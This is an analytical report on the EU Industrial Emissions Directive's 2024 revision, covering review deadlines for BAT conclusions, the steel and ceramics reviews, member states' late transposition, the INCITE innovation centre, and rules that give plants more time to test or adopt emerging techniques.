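Industry argues for slow change partly because furnaces and kilns run for decades, and a company that has just paid for a filter needs years to recover the cost. In its position paper *Revision of the Industrial Emissions Directive*, BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, urged legislators to keep changes "to the absolute minimum" and to preserve the flexible BAT-AEL ranges and the possibility of exceeding them. It warned that slow permit decisions can harm investment, but gave no figures.

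The steel sector's closure plans are better evidence for this side. EU-BRITE has asked which coke ovens, sinter plants and blast furnaces will shut between 2026 and 2034 or later. If the new conclusions appear in 2030, existing plants will have until 2034 to comply, and a coke plant due to close in 2035 would need new equipment for one year. The EEB replies that a planned closure should not weaken limits or data collection while a plant is running. It wants the conclusions to class coke-making and blast furnaces as "obsolete BAT", with a phase-out requirement and interim emission levels.

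Environmental groups argue that old ranges reward the plants that invest least, because a company that cleans up early competes with rivals who can lawfully keep their old equipment. The European Environmental Bureau (EEB) calculates that BAT conclusions apply an average of 12.2 years after the date of the plant data behind them. The Swedish agency's median implies about four years less, counting from the last questionnaires to the end of the compliance period. Part of the difference is probably because the EEB counts from the emission data in the questionnaires, which are older than the questionnaires themselves.

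The group also objects to how the EU sets the ranges, and contrasts this with US rules. In US categories with more than 30 sources, the standard for existing plants can be no weaker than the average of the best-performing 12%. The EU range for suspended solids from chemical plants covered about 72% of the data points. US regulators also use new stack tests, usually three one-hour runs, instead of data from past years. This is quicker, but three hours of testing provide less information about how a plant's emissions vary than years of monitoring do.

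To give industry a reason to finish reviews quickly, the EEB proposed that the Commission tighten all existing BAT-AELs by a politically chosen "improvement factor" if no revised BREF appeared by August 2028. With a factor of 20%, for example, a ceiling of 150 milligrams would fall to 120. But the new limit would not be based on evidence that plants in the sector can meet it, and BusinessEurope wants to keep the evidence-based process intact. Neither Article 13 nor Article 21 of the revised IED contains such a fallback.

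BusinessEurope and the EEB both accept that the process is slow, but BusinessEurope, which calls it "already long and complex", concludes that legislators should be cautious about adding sectors, whereas the EEB concludes that reviews need to speed up. A document that is due after eight years and arrives after eighteen gives investors little certainty. BusinessEurope itself asks for fixed time limits on permit decisions. A fixed calendar for reviews would let companies plan their spending around known dates, though it would not settle how strict the emission limits should be.

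## The 2024 deadlines for reviews and the first documents to test them

The 2024 revision gave reviews a calendar of roughly this kind. Article 13 of the European Union directive now has four rules on how often, in what order and how fast the Commission reviews the documents:

| Subject | Rule | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | The exchange of information "shall aim at an eight-year review cycle" | An aim |
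| Order | Documents with the highest potential to improve the protection of health or the environment come first | A duty, with no method for ranking documents |
| Length | The exchange of information "shall not exceed four years" per document | A fixed limit, with no penalty |
| Forum opinion | The Forum gives its opinion within six months of the working group's final meeting | A fixed limit, with no penalty |

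The eight-year aim used to appear only in a recital, so moving it into an article makes it somewhat stronger. But "aim at" requires only an effort, and the rule on the order of reviews gives the Commission a reason to miss the deadline for one document while it reviews another with larger benefits. The Commission sets the order in a work programme and must ask for the Forum's opinion on it. Steel was an easy choice because the estimated benefits of the last conclusions were about ten times the investment costs. Choosing between cement and glass would be harder because Article 13 provides no common measure for comparing, say, a cut in dust with a cut in carbon dioxide emissions.

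Article 13 also now allows only the Commission, and officials who have signed a confidentiality agreement, to see confidential business information from plants. Industry and environmental groups normally receive an anonymised version. The restriction may persuade operators to hand over the cost data they have often withheld, but anonymising hundreds of questionnaires takes time.

### When the four years begin and end

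The directive does not define when the exchange of information begins or ends, and the effect of the four-year limit depends on both dates. Applied to the six completed reviews from waste treatment to slaughterhouses, a limit of 48 months would have had these results:

| Start | End | Reviews within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Kick-off meeting | Final meeting | 5 of 6 |
| Reactivation of the working group | Final meeting | 3 of 6 |
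| Reactivation of the working group | Forum opinion | 0 of 6 |
| Reactivation of the working group | Publication | 0 of 6 |

The exchange of information most likely runs from the reactivation of the working group to the final meeting. EU-BRITE dates the start of the steel review to the reactivation of its working group. Under Article 13, the Forum's six months run from the final meeting, which suggests that the exchange is over by then. The exchange could arguably end later, because recital 21 refers to the Forum as the "forum for exchange of information" and its opinion could therefore count as part of the exchange.

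On the most likely reading of the limit, the bureau had already met it in half of these reviews. The limit would have shortened the ferrous metals review by 15 months and the food and slaughterhouses reviews by five months each.

An overrun has no automatic consequences; the old conclusions stay in force and the working group carries on. A member state could sue the Commission in the EU courts for failing to act, but a judgment would not supply the missing plant data. Participants who prefer the old limits therefore lose nothing if a review takes five years instead of four.

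### The Forum's six months

Past opinions came five to eleven months after the final meeting, so a six-month deadline is tight but feasible. The four months planned for the final draft and the eight weeks the Forum has to read it take up almost all of that time.

The ceramics document was the first to test the deadlines. At a meeting that ended on 6 February 2026, experts finalised what EU-BRITE (2026) called "the first BAT conclusions under the IED 2.0", so the Forum's opinion was due by early August. The bureau finished its final draft in April, early enough for the Forum to meet the deadline. But on 22 November the bureau's news page listed no opinion on ceramics. The Forum probably missed its first deadline, although the page is not a complete record.

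The next test is the document on surface treatment of metals and plastics. Its final meeting ended on 2 October 2026, so the Forum has until 2 April 2027.

The revision sets no deadline for the committee vote, adoption and publication that follow the Forum's opinion. These steps took just over seven months for the foundries document and about six months for the existing steel conclusions. The Forum gave its opinion on the foundries document at a meeting on 29 and 30 April 2024, according to EU-BRITE (2024), and the conclusions appeared in the Official Journal on 6 December, according to a later notice from EU-BRITE (2024). The Forum dealt with the steel conclusions on 12 and 13 September 2011, according to EU Monitor, a website that follows EU decision-making, and the Commission published them the following March.

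### The revised guidance and partial reviews

The revision also required the Commission to amend its 2012 guidance, Decision 2012/119/EU, by 1 July 2026. The committee of member state representatives backed the draft on 13 July, twelve days after the deadline. The Commission then had to adopt it, but in mid-November Europalov, a Norwegian website that tracks EU legislation, still listed it as a draft.

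The delay does not seem to come from the committee stage. On the same day in July, the committee approved operating rules for large pig and poultry farms, and the Commission adopted those on 8 October, according to The Brussels Times' *EU cracks down on farm emissions, targeting major livestock producers by 2032* (2026). That was still five weeks after the directive's deadline of 1 September.

Europalov's *Industriutslippsdirektivet (IED)* (2026) includes the responsible Norwegian ministry's summary of the draft. The draft repeats the eight-year and four-year periods and changes the steps of a review. Working groups will also have to consider resource efficiency, the circular economy, greenhouse gases, biodiversity and critical raw materials, as well as emissions. The draft gives defined roles to the European Chemicals Agency, the European Environment Agency and INCITE. The ministry expects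 stricter and more extensive permits as a result. It may be right, but every added topic needs data, and data collection was already one of the slow steps.

The draft's most promising answer to that problem is the partial review, in which the working group reopens only part of a document. The bureau could then, for example, add continuous dust monitoring for electric arc furnaces to the steel document without collecting new data on coke ovens. A small update could take much less time than a full review, because drafting time seems to depend heavily on how many emission levels the group has to settle.

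The usefulness of partial reviews depends on two legal points. First, under Article 21(3), new BAT conclusions for a plant's main activity oblige the authority to reconsider "all the permit conditions". On a literal reading, this applies even if the Commission has changed only one chapter, so frequent small updates could mean frequent full permit reviews. Second, it is unclear whether a partial review restarts the eight-year period. If it does, the Commission could formally meet its eight-year aim while most of a document went without review.

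### When plants have to follow the new law

Even after a review, the 2024 rules reach existing plants in stages. Directive (EU) 2024/1785 ties most of them to the next set of BAT conclusions, with a final date in case none appears:

| Plants | When the new rules apply | Final date |
|---|---|---|
| Existing plants in sectors the IED already covered | Up to four years after BAT conclusions published after 1 July 2026 | 1 September 2036 |
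| Existing battery factories and metal mines, new to the IED | Up to four years after their BAT conclusions | 1 September 2034 |
| Existing cold-rolling mills and textile finishers, new to the IED | Up to four years after 1 July 2026 | 1 July 2030 |
| Large pig and poultry farms | In stages, by size of farm | 2032 |

Some permit updates make the rules apply earlier. If an authority reopens a steelworks permit because of serious pollution, for instance, it must set the strictest achievable limits at that point.

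According to Recital 62, the dates are so distant because national authorities and plants need time to comply, and the Commission needs time to write conclusions that take the new law into account. Legislators chose 12 years for existing activities and 10 for new ones because of "the number of BAT reference documents that need to be reviewed". The 12 years match the eight years to review every document once plus four for existing plants to comply.

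The 2036 deadline limits how long plants can avoid the new law, but it does not update the evidence. If there are no new conclusions for glass by then, a glassworks would have to meet the strictest limit it can achieve within a range set in 2012. The new binding levels for resource use, such as water consumption, have no final date, because the authority can only take them from new conclusions.

This process can be slow. The conclusions for foundries, for example, came out in December 2024, too early to trigger the new rules. If the next ones appear exactly eight years later, the four-year period will end in December 2036, three months after the final date.

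### No country ready on time

All of this also depends on member states transposing the directive into national law. They had to do so by 1 July 2026, and none of the 27 notified the Commission that it had fully done so. On 25 September the Commission sent every government a letter of formal notice, the first step in infringement proceedings, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026).

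The governments had two months to reply. If the Commission finds a reply unsatisfactory, it can issue a reasoned opinion, the last formal step before it can go to court. EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) covered the Commission's November package of infringement decisions on the 19th. The package came a few days before the two months were up, so a reasoned opinion then would have been unusually early.

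Some countries may have transposed part of the directive, since the Commission complained only that none had notified complete transposition. Governments may also have been waiting for the outcome of the simplification proposal that the Commission made in December 2025. Despite the delay, the deadlines in Article 13 bind the Commission and the Forum, because they need no national law. Operators' duties depend on transposition, because under EU law a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a company.

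### Steel as the test case

The steel review is a better test of the four-year limit than the ceramics review, which began before the limit existed. The steel group started on 6 March 2026, when the limit was in force. By then the existing conclusions were 14 years old, so the Commission had already missed the eight-year aim by six years.

If the exchange of information ends with the final meeting, that meeting must take place by March 2030 and the Forum must give its opinion by September 2030. The next table adds seven months for the vote and publication, as for foundries, and compares the result with the pace of earlier reviews:

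| Assumption | New conclusions published | Existing plants comply by |
|---|---|---|
| Four years include the Forum's opinion | October 2030 | October 2034 |
| Four years end with the final meeting | April 2031 | April 2035 |
| Median of earlier reviews (72 months) | March 2032 | March 2036 |
| Slowest earlier review (84 months) | March 2033 | March 2037 |

Steelworks replacing their blast furnaces may get more than four years to comply. At the slowest pace, authorities would have to apply the strictest-limit rule to the 2012 ranges in September 2036, then update permits to match the new ranges within the next six months.

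Meeting every deadline would therefore save about 11 to 17 months compared with the median review. That is useful, but small compared with the 19 years between the old conclusions and new ones in April 2031. Most of those years passed before anyone restarted the working group, and only the eight-year aim, the weakest of the timing rules, addresses that wait. By April 2035, the emissions data for 2024 to 2026 would also be between eight and eleven years old.

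To save time, the bureau now collects more information before the kick-off meeting, a practice it calls "frontloading". The 18-section steel survey that the EEB answered contains proposals that members can accept or reject. The bureau drew on sources including a screening of existing permits, emissions data from an EU portal and an INCITE report on new techniques. It wants the group to settle most of the key environmental issues at the kick-off meeting.

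Frontloading went quickly for the new document on battery factories. The bureau opened the first survey on 27 February 2026 and held the kick-off meeting from 15 to 17 June, with more than 80 participants. Steel has been slower, and by 22 November, more than eight months after the group started, the bureau had not reported a kick-off meeting on its news page. That wait is within the range of earlier reviews, but a late kick-off now leaves less time for the rest of the review.

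Direct reduction plants pose a different problem, because most of those planned in the EU are not yet running. The EEB expects at least two to be operating by mid-2027, which would let the group draft conclusions for them from 2028. It has asked the bureau to work on the other chapters first and to accept data from these plants as soon as they have any. Plants that start up in 2029 or 2030 will probably be too late for the group, which has to finish by March 2030. A shorter review leaves less time to wait for new evidence, so the bureau may need to add it through a partial review soon afterwards.

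### More documents than the bureau can review

The steel document is one of at least five in progress in late 2026. The others cover ceramics, surface treatment of metals and plastics, large-volume inorganic chemicals and battery factories. Five is close to the six to eight documents the bureau could work on at a time in 2020.

The revision has increased the total workload. The IED now covers factories that make at least 15,000 tonnes of battery cells a year, and mines for 15 metals and ores, including lithium, copper, iron and bauxite. It already covered landfills, but EU law treated the requirements of a separate 1999 directive as their BAT. The 2024 revision removed that rule, so the Commission can now write BAT conclusions for landfills, where methane is a major concern.

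New documents tend to take longer, since the working group has no earlier version to build on. If the battery group takes four full years from its first survey, and the later steps take as long as they would for steel, the conclusions will come out around March 2031. Existing battery factories would then have about three and a half years before the final date of September 2034.

The cycle covers between 24 and 33 documents, depending on what the Commission does with the oldest ones. Pig and poultry farms leave the cycle because they now have their own operating rules, so 21 of the 22 existing sets of conclusions remain. Batteries, mining and landfills add three. The older documents that still have no conclusions under the IED would add up to nine more, counting the two on large-volume inorganic chemicals as one.

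If each review takes the full four years, an eight-year cycle means half the documents are always under review. That is 12 to 17 reviews at once, one and a half to nearly three times as many as the bureau could handle in 2020. The bureau's scientific staff, 16 people in 2022, would have to grow by about the same factor unless each review needs fewer people. Recital 21 acknowledges the increasing workload and calls on the Commission to "commit adequate resources", but gives no figure. The alternative is to finish each review in the two to three years planned in 2012.

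Since March 2012 the Commission has published 22 sets of conclusions, or about 1.5 a year, but an eight-year cycle needs three or four a year. New conclusions must appear by September 2032 to give existing plants four years before the final date in 2036. At the old pace, the Commission would publish only about nine more sets by then. According to recital 62, most activities are expected to have new conclusions well before the final date. But unless the pace at least doubles, the 2024 rules will first apply to most sectors in 2036, with emission ranges from their old documents.

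## INCITE and the route of new techniques into conclusions and permits

Faster reviews would still rest on what existing plants achieved in past years, so the 2024 revision also aimed to bring in evidence on techniques that few plants use yet. According to Recital 40 of the directive, the Commission's evaluation had found the IED "not dynamic enough" and too weak in its support for new processes. EU legislators responded with an innovation centre, INCITE, and with rules that let authorities give plants more time to test or install new techniques.

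### How INCITE finds and assesses a technique

Article 27a requires the Commission to run the Innovation Centre for Industrial Transformation and Emissions (INCITE). The centre collects and analyses information on techniques that could cut pollution, greenhouse gases or resource use in sectors under the IED. It does not approve techniques, and an operator can install one that INCITE has never examined.

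Technology suppliers, research institutes and industrial companies can submit techniques on INCITE's online platform. INCITE's staff also search for techniques, often among EU-funded projects, and label the ones they find "identified by INCITE".

A technique should have a technology readiness level (TRL) of at least 6–7 to qualify. TRL 6 means someone has demonstrated the technology in an industrially relevant environment, and TRL 7 means a prototype of the whole system has worked in an operational environment. At TRL 9 the technology is in full commercial use. The threshold excludes laboratory results, for which nobody can yet give emission figures at plant scale. The threshold appears only in recital 40, so it is not binding by itself.

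For each steel technique the staff assessed four things, according to Aries, Retsoulis and Gonzalez Cuenca (2026), who wrote INCITE's report on the sector:

- its maturity, expressed as a TRL
- its environmental performance, such as emissions to air and water, greenhouse gases, energy use and recycling
- its cost-effectiveness
- its cross-media effects, meaning new burdens on the environment that it creates while reducing others

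The staff also gather information at workshops and on visits to first-of-a-kind plants. About 250 people attended the first workshop, on steel, in Seville in May 2025. The centre must publish its findings unless EU rules on access to environmental information protect them, for instance as trade secrets.

Under Article 27a, the Commission "shall take into account" these findings when it plans which BREFs to review and when it writes or revises one. It must consider them but need not follow them. So far, they have had little influence on the order of reviews. *Best Practice* (Jarnerud Örell, Sundberg and Blixt, 2026), the final report of the Swedish project Impact INCITE, reports that the Commission based its work programme on the age of the documents, not on INCITE's findings. Age is a reasonable criterion, since 14-year-old conclusions are still in force for steel and glass, but it does not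 show where new techniques have made the biggest improvements possible.

### What the centre has published since 2024

The Commission opened INCITE on 21 June 2024. The Joint Research Centre's agenda for the launch event, *EU Innovation Centre for Industrial Transformation and Emissions* (2024), invited investors as well as companies and member states. Virginijus Sinkevičius, then the environment commissioner, said the centre would "reduce investment risks" (IEU Monitoring, 2024). The platform went online in October with about 20 sample techniques, according to *INCITE platform out for submission of clean technologies*, a notice from the Cypriot organisation EOC.

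Article 27a sets no budget or staff number. In a flyer, INCITE (2025) gives its address as unit B5 of the Joint Research Centre, which also houses EU-BRITE. Ten people wrote INCITE's first annual report, including all three who wrote the steel report, which suggests that the team is small. INCITE may therefore compete for experts with EU-BRITE, which runs the reviews and already has too few people for an eight-year cycle.

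The Commission must also adopt an implementing act setting out how the centre works, but the directive gives no deadline. In 2024 Aries expected the act in 2026, and in February 2026 Jarnerud Örell and colleagues still said it was planned for that year. INCITE opened its platform, held workshops on steel and cement, and began assessing techniques before it had formal rules.

The annual report, *Technical Report on Innovative Techniques* (Aries, Fereres and colleagues, 2026), came out on 1 June 2026, about six months later than Aries had announced. It maps 563 demonstration projects in Europe from 2020 to 2025. About 71% of them aim to cut greenhouse gases, 42% to cut other pollution and 30% to make production more circular, and many have more than one aim. The steel, chemicals, and cement, lime and magnesia sectors account for about 65% of the projects. The barriers it identifies are slow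 or difficult permitting, missing infrastructure and the financial risk of building the first plant of its kind.

These percentages describe only the projects that INCITE could find. More than 70% of those projects have EU funding, because EU-funded projects have to report on their work, whereas private and national investments are harder to find. Most are in western and central Europe. If a company develops a cleaner kiln with its own money and doesn't publicise it, the project will probably be missing from the data.

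The centre chose steel and cement for closer study. The two industries emit more than 40% of the greenhouse gases from energy-intensive industries in the EU, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Innovative techniques* (2026). INCITE left out chemicals, which had the second-largest number of projects, because the sector is so varied. Five chemical BREFs date from 2006 and 2007, so the working groups for chemicals will have the most to catch up on.

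### Thirty steel techniques, eighteen proposals

INCITE published its steel report on 18 May 2026, ten weeks after the steel working group started. The team assessed 30 techniques and proposed 18 for the review because they were mature and could bring significant environmental benefits.

The proposals went straight into preparations for the review. In its survey, EU-BRITE suggested covering all the innovative techniques described in one chapter of the report and asked members to name any that INCITE had missed. The EEB, for example, proposed the mining company Vale's iron ore briquettes, which are made at low temperatures and could replace sinter, ore baked into lumps for the blast furnace.

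The bureau has already proposed adding electric smelting furnaces to the document's scope because INCITE found that one major EU plant would introduce them during the review. These furnaces melt solid iron from direct reduction so that a conventional oxygen converter can turn it into steel. Without INCITE's finding, the group might have learned of the plant only after settling the questionnaire.

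How much the working group can do with such a finding depends on the data behind it. Two steel techniques on INCITE's platform differ widely in this respect: a heat recovery system that steelmakers can buy today, and hydrogen-based ironmaking, which is only now moving from pilot plants to full scale.

#### Heat recovery from electric arc furnaces

An electric arc furnace melts scrap with electricity, and its waste gas leaves at 1,500 to 1,800°C. Many plants quench this gas with water. A system from the Italian supplier Tenova instead cools it to about 750°C in one stage and about 200°C in the next, and uses the heat to raise steam. The furnace works in batches, so a tank evens out the steam supply. The plant can use the steam directly or generate electricity with it. A heat pump can also add heat from the furnace's cooling water to supply a town's heating network.

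The main figures in INCITE's *Heat recovery and district heating integration in EAF steelmaking* are:

| Criterion | Reported performance |
|---|---|
| Maturity | TRL 9, with 15 installations worldwide |
| Heat recovered | 160–250 kWh per tonne of steel |
| CO₂ saved, steam used directly | Up to 50 kg per tonne |
| CO₂ saved, steam used for electricity | Up to 20 kg per tonne |
| Water saved | 40–90 cubic metres an hour compared with quenching |
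| Investment, steam only | About €700 per kilowatt of heat, repaid in 2–5 years |
| Investment, with a turbine | About €4,500 per kilowatt of electricity, repaid in 2–10 years |
| Side effect | About 0.5 megawatts of electricity for the heat pump |

These data are useful for a working group, but they are not all consistent. The ORI Martin steelworks in Brescia, INCITE's main example, saves 13.5 kilograms of CO₂ per tonne of steel by generating electricity, and about 8,700 tonnes of CO₂ a year in total. If both figures count the same savings, the plant makes about 640,000 tonnes of steel a year. It recovers up to 40 million kilowatt-hours of heat a year, which at that output is about 62 kilowatt-hours per tonne, well under half the lower end of the general range.

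The annual figure may also include savings from district heating, in which case the plant makes less steel and recovers more heat per tonne. But it would have to make 250,000 tonnes a year or less to reach even 160 kilowatt-hours per tonne.

The figures for the heat pump do not match either. According to INCITE, the pump delivers up to 12 megawatts of heat, and seven to nine times as much heat as it consumes in electricity. Delivering 12 megawatts would therefore take 1.3 to 1.7 megawatts of electricity, not 0.5. Some of the 12 megawatts may come from the steam system.

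With 15 installations, the technique clearly works. It may be too well established to count as emerging, and the working group could consider it as a candidate for BAT. But the group would need measurements from several plants before turning these figures into a performance level.

#### Hydrogen direct reduction

In conventional ironmaking, carbon from coke removes the oxygen from iron ore, which produces carbon dioxide. In HYBRIT, a process developed by the steelmaker SSAB, the mining company LKAB and the energy company Vattenfall, hydrogen removes the oxygen instead, and the main by-product is water. The partners have run a pilot plant in Luleå in northern Sweden and plan a full-scale one in Gällivare by 2027. Another Swedish company, Stegra, is building a hydrogen-based steelworks in Boden.

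The potential saving is far larger than that from heat recovery. The EEB told EU-BRITE that direct reduction with pure hydrogen could eliminate up to 100% of greenhouse gas emissions, depending on how clean the electricity used to make the hydrogen is. A little CO₂ would remain, for example from the wear of carbon electrodes in the furnace that melts the iron.

There is much less data on other pollutants. ArcelorMittal's plant in Hamburg, which runs on gas, provides regular measurements of nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and dust. Its main stack belongs to the reformer, the unit that prepares the reducing gas. A plant that runs on pure hydrogen may not need a reformer, so its emissions could be quite different. The EEB suggests accepting a single year of data from new direct reduction plants, whereas EU-BRITE proposes three years for the sector as a whole. One year might be enough to set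 a provisional range, but the data would include start-up problems.

HYBRIT's maturity rating is also questionable, because INCITE gave it TRL 9, the level for full commercial use, in a list of techniques on its platform but described its status as "planned". Of the 21 techniques in that list, all of which INCITE had identified itself, eight had TRL 9. None of those eight was in operation. Two were planned, two were under construction and four were under development or testing.

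The ratings may refer to the level each project is meant to reach by its end, which a reader could easily mistake for the level already reached. In the annual report, 28% of the 563 projects are rated TRL 9. If those ratings are also targets, some of these techniques are less mature than they appear.

### How much time early preparation could save

The first saving in time would come at the start of a review. In six earlier reviews, the working group took a median of ten months to reach the kick-off meeting, twice as long as planned. If INCITE's reports help members agree earlier on what to cover, a review could be about five months shorter. No such saving has yet appeared in the steel review.

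INCITE can save little time in the later steps, because its information covers new techniques and a working group spends most of its effort on the performance of existing ones. Operators still have to fill in questionnaires, and experts still have to argue over the ranges.

Much more time could be saved if a technique is found in time for a review it would otherwise miss. The requirement could then come eight years earlier, even if the Commission keeps to its eight-year cycle.

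For this reason, EU-BRITE's most important proposal may be to collect performance data on INCITE's techniques throughout the steel review, as soon as the data become available. This would loosen the cut-off date that normally applies to new information. A hydrogen plant that starts up in 2027 would then have a good chance of being covered. If it missed the conclusions due around 2031, the next ones would follow in 2039 at the earliest, on an eight-year cycle.

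### Thin data and suppliers' claims

At INCITE's launch, Barbara Freund of the German environment ministry pointed out that emerging technologies are hard to regulate because there may be little data on their performance, as Agence Europe's *INCITE, European Commission welcomes new centre* reported. Eva Blixt, a member of the Forum, asked for a clear assessment method, reliable data and defined performance criteria. Christian Schaible of the EEB was optimistic about the centre but wanted the assessments to be transparent.

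Two years later, Blixt and her co-authors still wanted much the same. The three work for the Swedish steel producers' association Jernkontoret and the metals research institute Swerim, so they represent both organisations that submit techniques and companies that INCITE's findings will affect. Jarnerud Örell and colleagues urged the Commission to ensure that evaluations are "reliable, fact-based and transparent". They also wanted INCITE to include side effects for every technique, and to cover all kinds of pollution at its workshops instead of focusing on fossil-free production.

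Their most specific criticism concerns the TRL. Whoever submits a technique chooses its rating, so two suppliers can rate similar equipment differently. When INCITE has received several similar techniques, it plans to publish a "general TRL" for them in its annual report. This should help with common equipment, but not with a technique that only one supplier offers, because INCITE would have nothing to compare it with.

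Suppliers also have commercial reasons to present a technique favourably. INCITE gives a star to techniques it has evaluated, which can help suppliers get loans from banks and the European Investment Bank, according to Jarnerud Örell and colleagues. A mention in BAT conclusions could open a market of about 75,000 installations. Suppliers' figures may still be right, and for a new technique the supplier may be the only source. But comparing the Brescia plant's annual totals with its figures per tonne would have revealed the discrepancy, so some of the checking INCITE needs would take little work.

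Other companies would rather not submit anything. The Swedish team met firms that asked what they would gain and worried about their data, and INCITE had no standard cybersecurity agreement to offer them. Publicly funded projects and confident suppliers will therefore probably be overrepresented on the platform.

Impact INCITE, which ran from November 2024 to December 2025, shows how much finding new techniques depends on who looks for them. Three Swedish state agencies funded the project. Its members, who included SSAB, LKAB and Kanthal, a maker of electric heating equipment, aimed to get ten Swedish techniques onto the platform. The team asked funding agencies for lists of projects and searched their websites, but few agencies had organised their records in a way that helped, so the team had to sort the projects by hand, which took a lot of work.

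The effort worked for steel, where a third of the speakers at INCITE's workshop came from Swedish organisations. The next workshop, on cement, lime and magnesium oxide, had no Swedish speakers, because the project had concentrated on steel and nobody had done the same work for cement. Many suppliers and research institutes never hear of the workshops because they do not belong to the Forum, whose members receive the announcements.

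Jarnerud Örell and colleagues concluded that each country needs a permanent contact point with stable funding, and that research funders could eventually require projects to consider registering their results. They wanted to increase Swedish influence, but their conclusions also imply that a working group in Seville can infer little about the techniques used in a country from its absence from INCITE's lists.

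### How a technique gets into BAT conclusions

An INCITE finding has no legal effect on a plant. It first has to go through a review, in which the working group decides whether the technique is BAT, emerging or neither.

Before the revision, BREFs described emerging techniques in a separate chapter, outside the BAT conclusions. Under the new definition in Article 3, the conclusions now cover emerging techniques and their associated emission levels. The directive defines these levels as the range that plants achieve with an emerging technique "under normal operating conditions".

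This requirement is hard to meet. A technique counts as emerging only if companies have yet to develop it commercially, but someone has to run it under normal conditions for long enough to produce a range. Most pilot plants will not have done this. Jarnerud Örell and colleagues add that plants using the technique have to take part in the review's data collection, for instance by filling in the questionnaire. A working group can still describe a technique without such data, but it will have no sound basis for setting an emission level.

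The group must also distinguish emerging techniques from BAT. This matters to companies because if an electric kiln counts as BAT, its emissions can help determine the range that every plant must meet, but if it counts as emerging, operators can ignore it. That helps explain why the ceramics industry disputed the distinction, among other points.

Once a technique is in the conclusions, most of what follows is optional:

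| Step | Article | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Member states encourage emerging techniques | 27 | A duty, but only "where appropriate" |
| The Commission takes INCITE's findings into account | 27a | A duty to consider them, not to follow them |
| The authority exempts a plant that tests an emerging technique | 27b | An option for the authority |
| The authority gives a plant six years to reach the emission levels of an emerging technique | 27c(a) | An option, but the resulting limit binds the plant |
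| The authority sets values for resource use with an emerging technique | 27c(b) | An option, and the values are only indicative |

The directive never requires an operator to install an emerging technique. This is consistent with the rule that authorities may not prescribe technology, and it protects companies from having to buy equipment that turns out not to work. Until a later review declares an emerging technique BAT, it can therefore influence a permit only if the operator wants to use it.

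### Thirty months to test a technique

An operator that tries out new equipment risks breaking its permit, because emissions may rise while engineers adjust the process. Article 27b lets the authority exempt the plant for up to 30 months from the limits based on BAT and the levels for resource use. The exemption can also cover two of the IED's basic principles, which require operators to take all appropriate preventive measures and to apply BAT. The authority must still meet its duties under Article 18 on environmental quality standards.

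When the period ends, the operator must either stop the test or meet at least the ordinary BAT-AELs. The new technique doesn't have to perform better than BAT. It doesn't have to appear in the conclusions either, so operators can use this route for techniques that no working group has discussed.

Tests could previously last at most nine months, according to Jarnerud Örell and colleagues. That was too short to observe a technique through all four seasons, let alone to repair early faults and measure again. With 30 months, a plant could spend half a year on adjustments and still record two full years of emissions. The longer test could produce the data a working group needs if the operator shares the results, which Article 27b does not require.

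The longer period means that people near the plant could live with emissions above the usual limits for two and a half years. The authority can reduce the risk by granting a shorter exemption or attaching conditions to it.

### Six years instead of four

Article 27c is for operators who want to go beyond testing. The authority may extend the usual four-year compliance period to six years if it sets emission limits that keep the plant within the levels associated with an emerging technique. For example, a steelworks that would otherwise have to comply by April 2035 could have until April 2037. A separate rule allows even more time for completely rebuilding a plant.

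The environment gains from this exchange only if the later limit is sufficiently strict. During the two extra years, the plant may go on emitting at its old level. Suppose that:

- E is the plant's annual emissions before the change
- B is its annual emissions with BAT
- T is its annual emissions with the emerging technique

The extra pollution from waiting is 2 × (E − B), and the plant makes up for B − T of it in each later year. The number of years it takes to recover the loss is therefore:

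years to break even = 2 × (E − B) / (B − T)

For a plant that emits 100 tonnes a year and would emit 60 with BAT, the results are:

| Emissions with the emerging technique (tonnes a year) | Years to break even after the sixth year |
|---|---|
| 40 | 4 |
| 50 | 8 |
| 55 | 16 |
| 60 | Never |

The case in the last row could arise in practice, because a technique can also count as emerging if it matches existing BAT at a lower cost. The conclusions could then give it the same emission levels as BAT, and because Article 27c sets no minimum improvement, a plant that used it would get two more years without ever polluting less. A working group could prevent this by giving emission levels only for techniques that are clearly cleaner, or an authority could refuse the extension.

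The operator also takes a risk. If the new technique still does not work after six years, the operator has to meet a stricter limit than its competitors do, and has to meet it without the equipment it was counting on, because the article does not provide for a fallback to the ordinary BAT-AELs. Two extra years may be a modest reward for that risk, especially as lenders are already reluctant to finance the first plants of a new kind.

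In late 2026 the six-year option is largely unusable. An authority can use it only where BAT conclusions contain levels for an emerging technique, and the first set that could include them, for ceramics, is apparently still awaiting adoption. Authorities also need the overdue national laws that give them the new powers.

### What became of the emerging techniques of 2012

Working groups have listed emerging techniques before, so their record gives some idea of how well they can predict what industry will adopt. The existing steel BREF (Remus and Aguado-Monsonet, 2012) has 22 entries in its chapter on emerging techniques. In a 2026 survey, EU-BRITE asked members what had become of each.

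The EEB commented on six of the 22. Its comments on two entries describe what happened to the techniques:

- In top gas recycling, a blast furnace reuses its own waste gas after the operator has removed the carbon dioxide. According to the EEB, steelmakers have not deployed it for economic reasons and because it can cut greenhouse gases only to a limited extent.
- Carbon capture and storage on blast furnaces has "not progressed at all", which the EEB attributes to high costs, a limited effect on emissions and scarce storage capacity.

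The other four comments are mostly policy positions and do not establish whether the techniques work. The EEB wants steelmakers to use hydrogen in direct reduction plants, not in blast furnaces. It opposes promoting biomass because supplies are limited and demand could harm biodiversity. It rejects a new type of coke oven and the injection of waste into blast furnaces because it wants the industry to phase out both coke ovens and blast furnaces.

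The 22 entries therefore include at least two failures, and the number of successes is unknown. The others include ceramic filters for dust and nitrogen oxides, heat recovery from slag and a pressure control system for individual coke ovens. Some of these may now be in ordinary use. Steelmakers and national authorities know which equipment plants have installed, so their answers would be better evidence than the EEB's. If the working group publishes a verdict on all 22, INCITE could use it to check which kinds of technique experts tend to overrate.

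The experts of 2012 mostly expected improvements to the existing steelmaking process, but the largest investments now are in replacing it. About half of the entries on the list are improvements to coke ovens, blast furnaces or oxygen converters. None is for direct reduction as such, and the closest is one on low-carbon fuels and reducing agents. Yet besides the eight direct reduction plants due by 2030, Aries and colleagues counted sixteen confirmed electric arc furnace plants that can make about 35 million tonnes of steel a year.

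Direct reduction with gas was already an established process, and its recent growth owes much to climate policy and public money, which a technical group could hardly have predicted. INCITE should be better at spotting such shifts because it follows funded projects and construction plans as well as equipment. But confirmed plants can still be cancelled, and publicly funded techniques can still fail commercially once the funding ends.

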